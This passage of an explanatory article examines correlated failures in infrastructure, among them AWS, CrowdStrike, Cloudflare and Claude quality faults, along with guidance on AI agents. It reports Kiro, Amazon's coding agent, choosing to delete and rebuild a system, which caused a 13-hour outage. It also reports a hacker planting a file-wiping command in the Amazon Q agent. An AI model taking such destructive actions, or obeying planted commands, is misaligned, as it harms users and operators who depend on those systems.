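3. The slow copy finally applied its old set, which replaced the newer one.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old set, so the database had no address at all.

The database was still working, but other programs could no longer find it. The deletion also left the records in a state that the automatic programs couldn't repair, so staff corrected them by hand. Amazon had run several copies of the program so that one could take over if another failed, and without those extra copies the collision couldn't have happened. Perrow's point about safety devices applies here, as it did to AT&T in 1990.

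The database was back in under three hours, but full recovery took more than 14. A system that manages Amazon's servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for fixing it. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system selectively. Amazon then switched off the address-updating automation worldwide until it could add protections. Recovery depended on people who understood the automation well enough to improvise, and on having a way to run the service without it.

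### The same update

On 19 July 2024, in another failure that involved no AI agent, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file made the software try to read a 21st input when there were only 20, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, including computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres.

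CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed each time they started could not download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Centralised software had broken the machines in minutes, but the work of repairing them by hand grew with their number. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would need more than two million hours of work.

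Some customers had deliberately stayed one or two versions behind on the main program so that others would find its faults first. This did not protect them, because the version setting did not cover this kind of file. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages and let customers control when they received them.

A hosted AI model can change in a similarly hidden way. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The service stayed up, so a customer whose backup started only when Claude went down would have kept using the degraded answers. An operator can request a fixed version of a model but can't stop the provider from changing the infrastructure that runs it.

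There is no public record of a model update disrupting several telecom or power networks, but the opportunities for such a disruption are increasing. Deutsche Telekom is moving from upgrades every few years to releases every six to nine months, according to de Looper. Smaller releases are easier to test and reverse, so more frequent releases need not increase the risk if networks do not all install them on the same night.

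### The same tools or instructions

Different models can receive the same bad instruction. The nearest thing to a real test of this route is an incident that the news site 404 Media reported in July 2025. A hacker had slipped a command into Amazon Q, a coding agent, telling it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version through an editor extension with more than 900,000 installations, though not all of them had that version. According to Amazon, an error in the hacker's code kept the command from running.

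Network operators are starting to standardise the links between their agents. TM Forum describes a project that builds shared infrastructure on A2A-T, a telecom version of a protocol through which agents exchange tasks. It argues that without a standard way to coordinate and audit decisions, operators can't trust agents from several suppliers to work together. That is a good reason to have a standard, but a flaw in a widely used implementation could affect otherwise unrelated agents, much as the flaw in DSC's signalling software affected separate telephone networks in 1991. No such failure among network agents is on record.

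### The same faulty data

RAN Guardian gets information about events from public websites and social media. If someone announced a false concert and many accounts repeated it, the repetition might look like confirmation. The agent checks what it finds, but Geelen does not explain how. The harm would probably be small because the agents also measure actual demand before they act. Agents that relied on a shared weather forecast, map or clock would have fewer ways to notice an error.

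There is no documented case of false data misleading agents at several operators. Ordinary software has failed this way many times, most recently at Telstra in July 2026, when one wrong clock stopped parts of a mobile network from connecting phones.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 followed the same pattern and also affected AI companies. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that listed the signals Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic. Cloudflare regularly sent new copies of this file to all its machines, where the program that read it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit. ChatGPT and Claude, which are made by rival companies, both became difficult to reach because they used Cloudflare. Staff first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by stopping the new files and distributing an earlier one.

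### An AI agent's part in a local AWS outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region. Amazon and the Financial Times agree that an AI agent was involved but disagree about how important the agent's role was.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. A senior employee also described a second outage, involving another agent, and called both "small but entirely foreseeable".

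Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The Decoder quotes a narrower statement from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

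The two explanations of the December incident are compatible. Excessive permissions would have made the deletion possible, and the agent's choice would have caused it. Amazon did not mention the choice in its statement. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, so judging whether agents add risk requires comparing how often engineers and agents do such things when given the same job. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to working systems, which is sensible under either explanation.

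This failure was limited to one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon's computing, storage and database services kept working. Other copies of Kiro may well have had the same tendency to delete and rebuild, but nobody had given them the same task and permissions at the time. The deleted system also did not send out anything that made other systems fail. A correlated failure would have needed a common trigger, such as a fault in every region that engineers asked Kiro to repair on the same afternoon.

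### What the official guidance asks for

Governments have issued two sets of advice that apply to agents in infrastructure. CISA and its partners published the first in December 2025, for companies whose computers control physical equipment. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
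|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Consider established technology first; language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only, with autonomy increasing in stages |
| Human control | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved | Human approval before high-impact actions; people, not the agent, decide which actions need it |
| Fallback | Return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so | Rollback to a version known to behave well; agents stop and ask when uncertain |
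| Skills | Keep the manual skills needed when AI fails | Build staff's understanding of AI |
| Suppliers | Ask whether products work without the supplier's cloud; let the operator switch AI features off | Check outside components and allow only approved tools |

The advice fits past outages. It calls for setting thresholds for leaving AI control in advance, which would avoid the kind of delay that used up NATS's four hours in 2023. A product that works without its supplier's cloud would survive an outage like Google's. CISA warns that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, and that problems can grow before operators notice them. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

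A company can return to manual control only if it still has the controls and enough people to operate them, and the guidance sets no minimum for either. It can go back to an earlier model only if the provider still offers it, and providers retire old models. All the measures in the December document are voluntary.

Both documents address one organisation at a time and do not cover cases where many operators rely on the same model. A power company could follow every recommendation and still use the same model as every neighbouring company. This may not be a mistake for the individual company, since the most popular model may also be the best.

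The May document recommends that redundant agents validate each other's outputs and that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but it does not recommend using different underlying models. Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves 10% of bad changes. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 1% of them. If the second agent also approves 60% of the bad changes that the first let through, both approve 6%. High-risk actions also need a person's approval, which is a better safeguard if that person doesn't simply trust the agents' agreement.

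### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further in looking for shared suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and consider whether they depend too much on one supplier. The authorities used these registers to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once, and in November 2025 they named 19 for direct supervision. The list includes Deutsche Telekom and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

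The law protects finance, so it does not require telecom or power companies to report which AI models run their networks. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included powers for regulators to designate critical suppliers to essential services. These powers help only if regulators know which suppliers the services depend on. The December guidance already advises infrastructure companies to ask their suppliers about the AI models in their products and where those models are hosted. If regulators collected the answers, they could count how many operators rely on each model.

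### The case for agents

The risks of sharing suppliers must be weighed against how agents can help with ordinary outages, which are far more common. Besides the saving in labour, China Mobile reports resolving faults and complaints 30% faster on average. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel cut lost wireless traffic by 12.6% and repair times by 6%, according to Fierce Network. These are the companies' own results, and the difference between 30% and 6% suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the state of the network before agents are introduced.

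Automation can also do work that staff could not finish in time. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's automated network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep American customers connected. At five minutes each, the same adjustments would have taken people 2,500 hours.

Agents might also prevent some staff errors, which caused more downtime than hardware or software faults in the American records of the 1990s. An agent that compared every planned change with the current settings might have noticed that Rogers was about to remove a filter its core routers depended on. Such an agent wouldn't need permission to change anything, so its mistakes would do little more harm than a false alarm. There is no good public data yet on how many bad changes these agents catch in working networks.

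As a rough example, suppose a network loses 1,000 million customer minutes a year to ordinary faults, and agents reduce that by 30%, saving 300 million. A shared failure that cut off 10 million customers for ten hours would add 6,000 million lost minutes. The agents would reduce the total only if they caused such a failure less than once in 20 years, and no operator has used them for nearly that long.

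A backup provider can reduce downtime. Deutsche Telekom already buys from both Google and OpenAI, though it has not said that either can take over the other's work. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause, such as a Cloudflare outage, both would be down together for about four and a half hours a year, which is still only about a tenth of the downtime with one provider.

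Whether a backup works depends on what has failed:

| What the agents share | The same model from another host | A different model, with the same tools and data | Conventional automation or trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No help | Some help | Works |
| Provider | Works if the hosts have no common supplier | Works if the providers have no common supplier | Works |
| Update | Works if the other host has not installed it | Usually works | Works |
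| Tools or instructions | No help | Little help | Works if they do not use the same tools |
| Data | No help | Little help | Works if they can check another source |

The last column looks best, provided the older system or the staff can handle the load. Backup providers can also run short of capacity. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT went down, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble the same day. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overwhelmed them, though neither company confirmed it. Operators with the same backup provider would all switch to it at once, so they would need to reserve capacity in advance and test it under their combined traffic.
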